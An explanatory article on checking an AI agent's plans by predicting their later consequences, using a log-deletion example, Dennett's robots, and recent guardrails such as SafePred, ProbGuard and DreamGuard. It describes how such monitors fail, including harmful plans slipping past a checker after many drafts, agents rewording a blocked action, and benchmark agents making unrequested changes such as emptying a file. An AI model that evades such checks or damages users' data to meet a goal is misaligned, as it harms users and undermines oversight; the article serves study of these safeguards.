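# Checking an AI's plan by tracing its later consequences

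## What it means to check a plan by its later consequences

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending emails or moving a robot arm. A plan is the action or series of actions the agent proposes to take next. Some actions are hard or impossible to undo, so people who run agents often add a check before the agent carries out its plan. In a follow-on check, the checker predicts what the plan will lead to beyond its immediate effect, and uses that prediction to allow, change or stop the plan. The checker can be the agent itself, a second model, or a human who reads the plan before it runs.

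### An agent deletes some log files

In a hypothetical example, a company's server is running out of disk space, and an administrator asks an agent to free 40 GB. The agent finds a large folder of old log files, which are records of what programs have done, and proposes to delete them.

| Day | If the agent deletes the logs | If the agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The server has 40 GB more free space | The server stays short of space |
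| 3 | A billing job that reads the logs fails | The billing job runs |
| 60 | Auditors cannot trace payments | Auditors trace the payments |
| 90 | The logs are long gone | An existing rule deletes the logs |

The free space is the immediate effect. The failed billing job and the stalled audit are follow-on consequences, because they result from the immediate effect, later and in other parts of the company. They are also side effects, meaning changes that the agent's action causes but that are neither the task's goal nor a result the administrator wanted from achieving it. Not every follow-on consequence is a side effect. For example, with 40 GB free, the programs on the server can keep writing to disk, which is the later result the administrator wanted from the deletion.

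The human or separate system that judges the plan is the overseer. To judge a plan by its consequences an overseer needs a world model, which is anything that takes a situation and an action and predicts what happens next. A set of rules can serve as one, and so can a simulator or a language model. The horizon is how far ahead the prediction runs, in steps or in time; a horizon of seven days takes in the billing failure and leaves out the audit. The right-hand column of the table is a baseline, the course of events with which one compares the action's results. Here the baseline matters because of day 90. The agent's deletion costs the company its logs for ninety days, not for ever, and the audit happens to fall inside those ninety days. (Impact measures, which score how much an action changes the world, depend on a comparison of this kind.)

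### Checking the command and checking what follows from it

Suppose the overseer is software that does a present-state check, which means it reads each command, along with the machine's current state, and looks up whether a rule forbids it. Sensible rules would bar the agent from deleting databases, system folders and files that a program has open. The check would quickly catch a mistyped path that pointed at the customer records, and it would need little computation. Deleting old files from a log folder breaks none of these rules and is a routine chore on any server, so the command passes. On day 0 the billing job hasn't failed and the audit hasn't stalled, so the software can't detect either problem.

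*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls guardrails of this sort reactive, and gives log cleaning that leaves later audits with nothing to trace as an example of what they miss. *DreamGuard* (2026) makes a related complaint about risks that emerge only over many steps. The log example can be adapted to show this. An agent could compress the logs into an archive, delete the originals, and later, still short of space, delete the largest file it can find, which is the archive. No single command looks alarming. Both papers propose predictive guardrails of their own, so their account of competing guardrails should be read with some caution. But the gap they describe does not depend on their experiments, because a rule that refers only to the present cannot mention a harm that has not happened yet.

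A rule such as "Never delete logs that the billing job reads" would also have stopped the agent, and applying it involves checking only the present situation and command. But the person who wrote the rule had to predict the harm, and the rule covers only the case that person thought of. Such a rule is probably the best way to prevent a harm that keeps recurring, but it doesn't help with the audit if nobody thought of that in advance.

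A follow-on check starts with the same command and works out what will be true later if the command runs. Predicting the failure on day 3 takes only a few steps. The server's scheduler lists a billing job, the job's settings name the log folder as its input, and the deletion leaves that folder empty, so the job will fail at its next run. The facts needed for this prediction were all on the server on day 0. The audit problem is harder to predict. Perhaps only the finance department's calendar shows that auditors are coming on day 60, and only the auditors know that they trace payments through these files. A world model without that information has to rely on general knowledge of how companies work. So a follow-on check can in principle catch both harms, but it is much more likely to catch the first. It can also make a new kind of mistake, blocking a harmless deletion because it predicted a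 harm that would never have happened.

### Dennett's three robots

An agent might miss the billing failure even if all the facts needed to foresee it were on the server. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story about this kind of oversight in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984).

A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. However, the bomb is also on the wagon and comes out with the battery. R1 knew all along where the bomb was, but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would move it.

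Its designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. Faced with the same wagon, R1D1 proves that pulling it out will not change the colour of the walls. It has just started to prove that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels when the bomb explodes. The designers conclude that a robot must tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, so they build R2D1, which labels each implication and ignores the irrelevant ones. The bomb explodes while R2D1 is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications, one by one, to its list of things to ignore.

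The story illustrates that a check of a plan's later consequences must both find the ones that matter and stop in time. Either requirement is easy to meet without the other. R1 meets only the second, because it spends no time checking. R1D1 would presumably have considered the bomb eventually, but Dennett denies that a creature that needs a million years to solve a problem is intelligent.

Better information does not meet the first demand either. Dennett asks the reader to imagine that R1D1 has a perfect probability for every detectable effect of its action, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.5 that the door will open inwards, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. The list includes the number that should settle the matter, but the robot still has to pick it out from all the others. Dennett wanted a system that ignores most of what it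 knows without first inspecting each thing it ignores, though he did not claim to know how to build one.

He offered the story as an introduction to the frame problem, which began as a narrower difficulty in logic. A program that reasons by strict deduction needs statements of what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, for example that moving a box does not change its colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that with *M* kinds of action and *N* properties of the world, this takes almost *M* × *N* extra statements. Assuming that an action changes only what its definition lists would avoid writing them, but it would repeat R1's mistake, because the definition of pulling a wagon lists the wagon and not its load. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and updates the cup's position, but does not update the position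 of the spoon resting in it. An agent makes the same mistake when it records "logs gone, 40 GB free" and leaves "billing works" unrevised.

Logicians have more or less solved the narrow problem. The wider problem of how a reasoner could tell that it has revised everything its action affects is still open. The philosopher Jerry Fodor compared it to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. A rule to consider only what is relevant does not solve it, because relevance depends on the task. Taking out a cup matters to a robot making tea because the robot can now fill it, and to a robot cleaning the cupboard because the shelf underneath is now exposed. Another reply is that people overlook consequences too, so a machine that stops at some reasonable limit is no worse than a person. Fodor objected that this does not settle where the limit should go. His objection has philosophical force, but it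 seems less damaging to an engineer, who can choose a limit, test it and move it. The check will still miss harms beyond that limit, possibly including the bomb.

### The same mistake in present-day agents

If someone asks a language model what might break when old logs are deleted, it may well mention billing and audits straight away, without working through axioms as R1D1 did. But language models can still make R1's mistake of missing what else an action changes. *ProRAC* (2025), a study of language models that reason about actions step by step, reports that when an action affects several objects at once, the models sometimes update only some of them and ignore the indirect effects. The study connects these errors with the ramification problem, classical AI's term for the difficulty of working out an action's indirect effects.

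More recent agents also reach the goal and do damage on the way. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 150 harmless-looking tasks and automatically tested each result for success at the task and for a specific harm. In the paper's illustration, a user wants a script that appends one file to another without adding the same lines again if it runs twice. The agent meets this condition by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to modify. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without the harm. These figures don't estimate how often agents do damage in ordinary work, because the researchers searched for small changes of wording that led weaker models to succeed and do harm at once. They collected 1,046 such cases and kept the 150 that scored highest for quality.

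A second benchmark gives a much lower figure. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted every change the user had not authorized, harmful or not. The models made such changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. More than half of the runs with unauthorized changes involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before acting. Without the ambiguous tasks, the share among successful runs falls to 4.1%. The remaining tasks also contain deliberate traps, so even this lower figure doesn't measure the rate in everyday use.

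R1 did not foresee what would happen to the bomb on the wagon, but the coding agent almost certainly foresaw that the file would be empty, since it emptied the file on purpose to satisfy the condition about running twice. It did not treat the loss as something the user would mind, and a more accurate world model would not have changed that.

### The steps of the check, and where it can fail

In order, the check runs like this:

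1. Predict what the plan will lead to.
2. Decide how far ahead to carry the prediction.
3. Separate the side effects from everything else that changes.
4. Allow the plan, change it or stop it.
5. Put the predicted consequences before a human, if a human is to decide.

The check can fail in four places, and the first is the prediction. If the world model has no access to the server's scheduler, its prediction may leave out the billing job. The judgement of what counts can fail even when the prediction is good. The overseer might read that payment records will disappear and mistake this for routine tidying, much as the coding agent did with the source file.

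The outcome also depends on how the agent uses the prediction. After a warning about the audit, an agent may propose the same deletion in different words, or it may become so cautious that it never frees the 40 GB. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving a world model's predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety.

The last possibility is a plan selected because it looks harmless. Suppose the agent drafts twenty ways of freeing 40 GB and runs the first one that passes the check. The check rejects plans whose harm the world model detects, so any harmful plan that passes is one whose harm the world model missed. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything, and it becomes more likely as the agent submits more drafts.

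## Ways to predict what an action will lead to

A follow-on check can only catch harms that its world model predicts, so the source of that model matters a lot. Someone can write down what causes what on the server, or a program can count what happened in earlier runs. A language model can describe what will probably happen, or an administrator can try the action on a copy of the server and watch what happens. These methods need different information, and each would miss something on the log server.

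### Rules and causal models

The simplest world model lists the effects of each command. Deleting the contents of a folder empties it and frees the space on every server, but it causes the billing failure only on a server where a billing job reads that folder. The administrator could add this failure to the description of the delete command. However, moving the files, renaming the folder, compressing it or wiping the disk would also break billing, so those descriptions would need the same addition. Each description would also need an addition for every other program that reads the logs. Five such commands and four such programs require 20 statements, and every new program adds five more.

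This growing list of indirect effects makes the ramification problem hard. The usual solution attaches the effects to situations instead of commands. One general rule is that a program fails at its next run if its input is missing. Five statements then record which commands make the logs go missing, and four record which programs read them, so ten statements replace 20, and a new program adds only one. To make a prediction, the checker starts with the command's direct effects, looks for rules whose conditions now hold, adds their results, and repeats until nothing new follows. On the log server, the deletion empties the folder, which makes the billing job fail, and a further rule might add that customers get no invoices when billing fails.

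These rules need a direction, from cause to effect. Suppose the program has only the plain fact that the billing job works exactly when the folder named in its settings contains logs. After the deletion, the program must revise something to keep this fact true. It can conclude either that the billing job has stopped working or that the job's settings now name another folder that still has logs. Both conclusions change one extra fact, so a general preference for changing as little as possible doesn't distinguish between them. A causal rule supports the first conclusion, because an empty folder makes the job fail but doesn't change its settings.

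Causal models extend the same idea to quantities and probabilities. Each variable, such as "logs present" or "billing runs", has a formula that computes it from its direct causes. To predict an action's effects, the program sets the variable that the action controls, ignores that variable's usual causes, and recomputes everything that depends on it. Ignoring the usual causes matters when they also affect the outcome. Suppose the logs have only ever been missing during maintenance weekends, when administrators also switch billing off. Billing has then stopped every time the logs disappeared, whether or not it reads them. In the causal model, deleting the logs doesn't start a maintenance weekend, so the model predicts a billing failure only if it contains a link from the logs to billing.

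The output is a list of consequences with the reasons for each, and an administrator can check every step of the reasoning. On a server, the scheduler and the settings files already contain much of the necessary information, so this method is well suited to predicting the billing failure. It typically fails because a rule is missing. Nobody has written down that auditors trace payments through these files, so the checker predicts nothing about the audit, and its output looks the same as it would if the audit were safe. A rule can also have exceptions that its author forgot. If the billing job keeps its own copy of recent logs, the checker predicts a failure that won't happen.

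### Counting what happened in past runs

A program can also use recordings to learn which situations tend to end badly. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), formerly called Pro2Guard, does this with a Markov chain, a model with a fixed set of states in which the chance of moving to each next state depends only on the current one.

The method needs recordings of earlier runs, a definition of what is unsafe, and a short list of yes-or-no conditions that a domain expert considers relevant. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The conditions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The program converts every recording into a sequence of states and counts the moves between them. In this example,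 the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, so that move has a probability of 16.85% in the chain.

To see how the chain produces a prediction, suppose the company has recordings of 100 runs in which agents cleared disk space. Every run starts with a full disk and the logs in place. Some agents compress the logs into an archive and delete the originals. Each run ends with the logs either preserved in some form or lost, and the company defines losing them as unsafe.

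| Current state | Next: logs only in an archive | Next: finished, logs preserved | Next: logs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk full, logs in place | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Logs only in an archive | 10 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 16 of 50 |

The lower row counts 50 moves although only 40 runs reached the archive, because ten times an agent did something else and left the archive as it was. Let *a* be the chance that a run with archived logs eventually loses them. The loss can come at the next step, with probability 0.32, or the run can stay where it is, with probability 0.20, and face the same chance again:

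*a* = 0.32 + 0.20*a*, so *a* = 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.40.

From the start of a run, the agent can delete the logs directly or archive them first and lose them later:

0.10 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.26.

The chance of staying safe is therefore 74% at the start and 60% once the logs exist only in the archive. With a threshold of 70%, the monitor lets the run begin and warns after the compression. The company has lost nothing at that point, but 16 of the 40 earlier runs that reached this state went on to lose the logs. The chain adds much less when an agent proposes to delete the logs outright, because the company's definition of "unsafe" already covers that.

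If no recorded agent had deleted the logs at the first step, a chain built from raw counts would give that move a probability of zero, even if it were only rare. To avoid this, ProbGuard by default adds one to the count of every move that the experts consider possible. With three possible moves and 100 observations, a move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/103, or about 1%.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the method on household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o mini. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and 59.38% completed the task. When the monitor halted every run whose predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90%, unsafe runs dropped to 2.60%, but completed tasks also dropped, to 10.42%. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions at the same threshold gave 14.07% unsafe runs and 47.74% completed tasks, which shows that the same prediction can have very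 different results depending on the response to it.

The method was also tested on simulated driving. The reported warning times need some care because the longest, 38.66 seconds before a collision, comes from a threshold of 70%, at which the false alarm rate on safe drives was 100%. At a threshold of 30% there were no false alarms, and the average warning came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before a collision, depending on the scenario. The driving system was not a language model, so these figures are better evidence that the method works on other software than of how well it predicts the behaviour of agents.

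Each chain came from only 30 recordings, but by the paper's calculation, a driving chain would need 185 to 1,016 to estimate the risk to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. More recordings reduce the error from counting, but they do not correct a poor choice of states. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse set of states can leave out delayed effects and earlier events that still matter. This is the typical failure on the log server. If the recordings stop when the agent finishes clearing the disk, a run that broke billing three days later looks like a success. Recording for longer would probably reveal the billing failure, but covering an audit that happens once a year would take many years of recordings.

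### Language models as predictors

A language model can predict an action's consequences without a rule for each dependency or recordings from this server, because its training text contains plenty about log files, billing and audits. SafePred, which Chen and colleagues published in February 2026, uses a language model in this way to check agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing.

SafePred needs written safety policies before it can check anything. A language model extracts these from safety documents and merges duplicates, and the system adds a general policy that every action should serve the user's task. For each action the agent proposes, the predicting model receives that action, the task, the policies, the agent's current plan, up to seven recent steps, and a text description of the current screen.

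The model first makes a short-term prediction by describing in words what will change on the screen, such as which window will open, what text will appear, or whether a file will be saved. For the log deletion, it would predict an empty folder and 40 GB more free space.

Its long-term prediction is less detailed. Chen and colleagues avoid using a rollout, a step-by-step prediction in which each predicted situation is the starting point for the next, because errors build up over the steps and because an attacker or an outside event can change the situation partway. Their model instead writes one summary of what the action means for the rest of the task, covering whether it helps or hinders, whether it creates an obstacle that nobody can undo, and whether it departs from what the user wanted. For the logs, the summary might be that the deletion completes the task, is permanent, and could disrupt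 programs that use the files. This summary gives the overseer less to check than a rollout would. A rollout would include the billing job starting on day 3 when the folder is empty, and an administrator could look up whether that job exists.

The model then compares both predictions with the policies and lists the policies the action would violate, with an explanation. A fixed formula turns this list into a risk score. In the paper's worked examples, the threshold is 0.7 and each action scores either 0.8 or 0.0.

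If the score is low enough, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the model writes guidance that names the violated policy, explains what would happen and suggests an alternative. The agent revises its plan, proposes another action, and SafePred checks that one in the same way, up to a maximum number of attempts. (The published procedure does not specify what happens when the attempts run out.)

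In one case, a user asked an agent to write and test a script that makes the home folder read-only. The agent was about to run the script with administrator rights, which would bring up a password prompt. SafePred predicted that the agent would type the literal word "password", and that a password handled this way could end up in logs or saved scripts. SafePred rejected the action, and the agent then proposed waiting for the user to type the password.

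This case also shows how much the result depends on the policies. SafePred rejected the action because a policy forbade arbitrary decisions by the agent. On the log server, a policy against destroying records that other processes need would probably catch the deletion. If the only relevant policy is that actions should serve the user's task, the deletion may well pass, because freeing space is the task. The score could be 0.0 even if the prediction mentions billing. In Chen and colleagues' failure cases, vague safety criteria similarly led to wrong risk judgements even when the prediction was accurate.

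### How well SafePred did in tests

The main test used 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that control a desktop computer. The agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer language model, Qwen3-Max, made the predictions. The tasks most relevant to later consequences are the 44 that Chen and colleagues classed as long-term, using criteria such as whether an action makes later problems harder to detect or human auditing harder.

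On the 44 long-term tasks, the share of runs that complied with the safety policies rose from 93.2% to 100%, or from 41 tasks to 44. The paper also reports that the success rate on these tasks rose from 22.7% without SafePred to 35.0% with it, but the 35.0% can't be right, because no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives that percentage. It is the success rate for all 100 tasks. The 56 short-term tasks had a success rate of 42.9%, or 24 successes, which leaves 11 of the 35 total successes for the long-term group, a rate of 25%. The rows for the other guardrails on OS-Harm do add up when converted to tasks, so someone most likely copied the overall figure into the wrong column.

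The table below shows these counts, all worked out from the printed percentages.

| OS-Harm tasks | Complied: without SafePred | Complied: with SafePred | Completed: without SafePred | Completed: with SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risks (44) | 41 | 44 | 10 | 11 |
| Short-term risks (56) | 46 | 55 | 12 | 24 |
| All (100) | 87 | 99 | 22 | 35 |

SafePred seems to have helped the agent, but 12 of the 13 additional completed tasks involved short-term risks. On tasks with long-term risks, the agent complied in three more runs and completed one more task. A generic safety instruction, with no prediction, also achieved full compliance on the long-term tasks, but the agent completed only one of the 44 tasks. SafePred's advantage over this instruction is that the agent complied and still completed some tasks.

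The paper also tested SafePred with parts removed. Without the long-term prediction, compliance on the long-term tasks fell back by three tasks, to 41 of 44, and completion fell by one, to 10. This fits the claim that the summary helps, but the differences are again small. The table of these results repeats the 100-task figures for the full system, which makes each removed part look more important to task completion than it was.

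"Compliance" may also reveal little about later harm. A language model judged whether each run complied and whether it succeeded. SafePred's policies came from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it had the relevant rules, which a company deploying it might not manage to provide. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms. The harms also never took place. In such a test, a judge might mark the log deletion as a violation on day 0, but nobody would run the server until day 60 to find out what happened to the audit.

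*DreamGuard*, from a competing team, reports a much less favourable result for SafePred on SafetyDrift, a benchmark of recorded runs in which risk builds up over several steps. SafePred flagged 37.0% of the unsafe runs and 44.4% of the safe ones, so its warnings did not help tell the two apart on these recordings. Judging by the arithmetic, the percentages fit a sample of only 27 runs of each kind. The test also judged SafePred only as a detector, though it is designed to give feedback to an agent that can then change course. Still, that feedback can only help if the prediction behind it is roughly right.

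### Changes in later guardrails

Several guardrails from later in 2026 also predict an action's consequences before it is taken, but change how the prediction is trained, what form it takes, or when it is used.

A general-purpose language model has had no training in which parts of the future matter for safety. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, train a model for exactly that. Given the run so far, the model writes a summary of what will happen next, and then judges from the run and the summary whether the agent should continue. In training, the summary earns a reward with two parts:

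reward = (1 − *λ*) × similarity to what actually happened + *λ* × usefulness for the judgement.

Usefulness is how often the model reaches the correct safety label when given that summary. The best results came with *λ* at 0.5. The agent's success rate on harmless tasks fell from 68.0% to 35.1% when the reward was for similarity alone, and to 39.2% when it was for usefulness alone. The similarity result resembles the failure of Dennett's R1D1, which reached a correct but useless conclusion about the colour of the walls.

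Xiong and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates errors of prediction from errors of judgement. They measured how often attacks or unsafe actions got past the guardrail, averaged over three benchmarks. The rate was 14.9% for a version trained without forecasting and 7.2% for the full version, which writes its own forecasts. When they replaced the forecasts with summaries of what really happened next, which no real guardrail could have, the rate fell to 5.2%. The model's own forecasts therefore achieved about four fifths of the reduction possible with knowledge of the future. The remaining 5.2% got through although the model had a correct account of what was coming, which suggests that better prediction alone would not have stopped them. One limitation is that the training runs were simulated and another language model, GPT-5.5, wrote all their safety labels, so its mistakes may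 have carried over.

JANUS could suit the billing problem fairly well, because it takes into account what the agent did earlier. In the paper's example, an agent sets up a graphics program and later, for an unrelated task, plans to install a newer driver that would break it. The model's input would include the billing job's connection to the logs if the agent had set up the job earlier in the same session, but not if a colleague had set it up last year.

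*DreamGuard* predicts consequences as numbers instead of text. A small neural network keeps a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the run so far. When the agent proposes an action, the network predicts how those numbers will change, and computes one score for immediate danger and one for danger building up over the run. The researchers trained the second score with a target of 1 for the step just before a harmful action and progressively smaller targets for earlier steps. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, while SafePred took 7 to 20 seconds in the same tests.

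On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones, which is consistent with 26 of 27 unsafe runs and 1 of 27 safe runs. This was a favourable setting because DreamGuard had trained on other runs from the same benchmark. On AgentDojo, which tests agents against instructions hidden in the material they read, it flagged 29.4% of safe runs. Its predictions are also hard to use for anything except stopping the agent. An administrator who receives a score of 0.9 for the log deletion doesn't learn that billing is the problem, and neither does an agent looking for a safer way to free the space.

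SafePred, JANUS and DreamGuard intervene only after the agent has proposed an action. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also uses predictions to restrict what the agent can propose at its next step. Its guardrail runs on the server that supplies the agent's tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to software. When the agent calls a tool, a language model predicts the resulting situation and classifies it as safe, unsafe or critical. In a critical situation, nothing has gone wrong yet, but one more action could cause a catastrophe. SafeMCP blocks the call if the predicted situation is unsafe. If the situation is critical, it allows the call but removes the dangerous tools from the list the agent sees next.

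SafeMCP raised the safety score of a GPT-4o agent from 0.42 to 0.99 in ToolEmu, a test suite in which a language model imitates the tools. The agent's score for useful work fell from 0.25 to 0.22. Wang and colleagues built part of their training data with tools from the same suite and ran all their tests in simulation, so the 0.99 probably overstates how safe SafeMCP would make an agent that uses unfamiliar tools.

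After an agent compresses the logs and deletes the originals, SafeMCP might predict that the archive is now the only copy and withhold the delete command. That would save the archive, but it would also stop the agent from deleting a worthless cache, unless the server offers a separate tool for caches.

### Trying the action in a copy

An administrator can sometimes test a deletion on a copy of the server, where it does no damage, instead of forecasting its effects. The copy has the server's files, programs and settings, and runs as a separate machine. The administrator runs the deletion there, followed by the programs that would normally run over the next few days, and gets a record of what happened in the copy. The administrator then throws the copy away and decides what to do on the real server.

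The administrator can test the log deletion without waiting until day 3 by starting the billing job in the copy immediately or setting the copy's clock forward. The job will stop because its input is missing. Running the job in a second copy that still has the logs shows whether it would have failed anyway.

The great advantage of this method is that nobody needs to know about a dependency in advance. Suppose a former employee left behind a script that reads the logs every night. It may appear in no documentation, a rule-based checker may have no entry for it, and a language model may have no reason to mention it. In the copy the script runs and fails like any other program. So a trial can verify that this command, on this server in its present state, does or doesn't break the programs that ran during the trial. A report that runs once a quarter gets through unless somebody starts it or moves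 the clock far enough. (Some commands have a "dry run" option that lists the files they would delete. This is quicker, but it reveals only the immediate effect.)

The trial can miss consequences that depend on things the copy lacks. No colleagues work in the copy, so the trial won't reveal that someone in customer support opens the old logs by hand to settle complaints. The copy also lacks later events that come from outside the machine. The administrator can set the clock to day 60, but no auditors will arrive. The trial would therefore reveal the billing failure but miss the audit problem, unless someone already suspected a problem and tried to trace a payment in the copy.

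Outside connections create a more awkward problem. Suppose the billing job sends its invoices through a payment company. If the copy has no network connection, the job may fail because it can't reach that company, whether or not the logs are there, and engineers learn nothing about the effect of deleting them. If the copy does have a connection, the job may send real invoices to real customers. Engineers often avoid this by using a stand-in, a small program that imitates the payment company's replies. But those replies are predictions, and their accuracy depends on how well the program's author knows the payment company's system. When a language model supplies the replies, as in ToolEmu, the trial is largely another language-model prediction, even though the agent's side of the exchange looks like a real run.

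A trial can also go wrong because the people running it are mistaken about what the copy can reach. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in July 2026 that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests, so the models were not acting in the setting the tests assumed. The log server's administrator would do well to test the copy's isolation separately, for example by trying to contact an outside address from it before starting the billing job.

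## How far ahead the prediction can be trusted

Even a checker with access to the finance department's calendar would find the stalled audit on day 60 harder to predict than the billing failure on day 3. The checker can miss a link in the chain of consequences, and it can't examine every possible future. Small errors in its world model add up over time, and some systems magnify tiny differences until a detailed forecast is useless. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

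### Missed links and branching futures

Suppose a harm lies at the end of a chain of twenty links, and the checker notices each link with probability 0.95. If it notices or misses each link independently, the chance that it notices all twenty is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The chain that leads to the billing failure has only about three links. If the checker has a 95% chance of noticing each link, it has about an 86% chance (0.95³) of noticing all three. To have a 90% chance of noticing all twenty links in the whole chain, it would need about a 99.5% chance of noticing each one.

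In practice, misses tend to come in groups. A checker that can't see the finance calendar misses every link that depends on it. A checker that always missed either all the links or none would find the whole chain 95% of the time, while one that never missed more than one link at once would never find it, because twenty 5% chances of a miss add up to 100%. The 36% figure illustrates how quickly small gaps add up, and a real checker could do much better or worse.

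More information and a shorter chain both help with missed links. Someone who knows that auditors often ask for old records can infer "trouble with the audit" from "logs deleted" in one step. SafePred's long-term summary relies on direct inferences like this instead of a rollout.

Even a checker that misses nothing must handle events with several possible outcomes. The billing job might fail with an alert, fail silently or use a backup, and each outcome leads to further possibilities. With three outcomes per step, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths after ten steps. Predicting every step of every path would take 88,572 predictions, or about 25 hours at one second each.

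Many of these paths end in the same situation. If only the number of times each outcome occurred matters, and not the order, the 59,049 paths end in just 66 different situations. A program can also follow a random sample of paths, choosing each outcome with the probability the world model assigns it. If 1% of futures contain a harm, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however many paths exist. For a harm that occurs in one future out of 10,000, the program would need about 30,000 samples for the same chance, so sampling is practical for finding fairly likely harms but takes far more computation for rare disasters.

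### Small errors that add up

A sample of futures is only as accurate as the model that produces it. To see how a small error in each step affects a long prediction, we need to measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets give to the same event. If the billing job really fails with probability 0.90 and the model predicts 0.88, the distance is 0.02. A distance of 0 means the two sets are identical, and a distance of 1 means the model gives zero probability to everything that can really happen.

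Suppose that for any current situation, the model's probabilities for the next situation are within a distance *e* of the true ones. Let *d*(*t*) be the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones after *t* steps. The next step has two sources of error:

- The model starts the step with slightly wrong probabilities for the current situation. This carries forward an error of at most *d*(*t*), because applying the same rule to two sets of probabilities can't move them further apart.
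- The model's rule for the step is itself slightly wrong, which adds at most *e*.

Together these give

*d*(*t* + 1) ≤ *d*(*t*) + *e*.

The checker knows the situation at the start, so *d*(0) = 0, and therefore

*d*(*t*) ≤ *t* × *e*.

With *e* = 0.02, the distance after ten steps is at most 0.20. If the model then gives a harm a probability of 5%, the true probability could be as high as 25%. After 50 steps the bound reaches 1, the largest distance possible, so it no longer limits the error. A more careful argument gives a slightly better bound. At each step, the model and reality can go on agreeing with a probability of at least 0.98, so after 50 steps the distance is at most 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.64. Even with this bound, the prediction could miss a harm that happens in most futures.

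Both bounds describe the worst case, and many systems correct errors along the way. If the server restores its settings from a master copy every night, a wrong prediction about Monday's settings has no effect on Tuesday. If each step adds at most 0.02 of new error and only 90% of the existing error carries over, the distance never exceeds 0.02 / (1 − 0.90) = 0.20.

A bigger practical difficulty is finding out what *e* is. Engineers usually measure a model's error on ordinary runs, but the bound depends on the error in the situations this plan leads to. A harmful plan may well lead to situations those runs never included.

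### Errors that double

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny difference at the start grows until the two outcomes are completely different. Even a perfect model can't prevent this, because nobody can measure the starting situation exactly. If the error doubles every *T* days, then after *t* days it is

error at the start × 2^(*t*/*T*).

A forecast is useful until its error reaches some limit. Measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely delays that moment by log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doubling times. If errors double every two days, a tenfold improvement extends the forecast by less than a week, and a thousandfold improvement extends it by about 20 days.

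A server has some chaotic details too. Which of two programs reaches a file first can depend on a few microseconds, and the order may change what both of them do next. But the billing failure doesn't depend on such details, because an empty folder stops the job no matter when it starts. Similarly, we can predict that winter will be colder than summer even though we can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day six months from now. Chaos limits how far ahead we can predict details, but many averages and general patterns stay predictable for much longer.

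### How language models do over many steps

The arithmetic above uses invented error rates. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured real ones in *From Word to World* for language models that act as world models. They trained small models on tens of thousands of recorded runs, each at most 50 turns long, from text-based environments. These included ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (simple laboratory experiments), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (purchases on a shopping site).

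In the first test, a model received the real history of a run and predicted the next situation, which had to exactly match what happened. In the second, agents carried out whole tasks inside the world model, and the same actions were replayed in the real environment to see whether the tasks still succeeded. These are the results for a world model built on Qwen2.5-7B, with success rates averaged over seven agents.

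| Environment | Next situation exactly right | Success when agents act in the real environment | Success when their simulated actions are replayed there | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.87% | 61.51% | 59.19% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.60% | 45.43% | 41.13% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.60% | 99.47% | 91.58% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.05% | 30.17% | 20.13% | 0.67 |

The ratios are better than the single-step figures might suggest. If every error ruined a run and errors were independent, a model that is right 98.60% of the time would get through 50 turns in only 49% of runs. A model with WebShop's 79.05% accuracy would get through ten turns in only about 10% of runs. Some runs were probably short, and many errors evidently didn't affect the task. Some apparent errors in TextWorld were only differences in wording.

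However, the ratio measures only whether a task still succeeds, while a follow-on check depends on predicting what else happens. A world model that predicted 40 GB of free space but missed the billing failure would still score well, since the agent's task was to free the space. The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy per step, and it can exceed 1 when an agent happens to do better with actions it chose in the simulation.

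Information about the real environment greatly reduced errors. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the world model received a full description of the starting situation, including what was inside closed cupboards, but in WebShop it had to invent search results. When Li and colleagues started the WebShop simulation from real search results instead, the ratio for a GPT-4o agent rose from 56% to nearly 100%. For the log server, this suggests reading the scheduler and the settings files before predicting, and checking the server again whenever possible.

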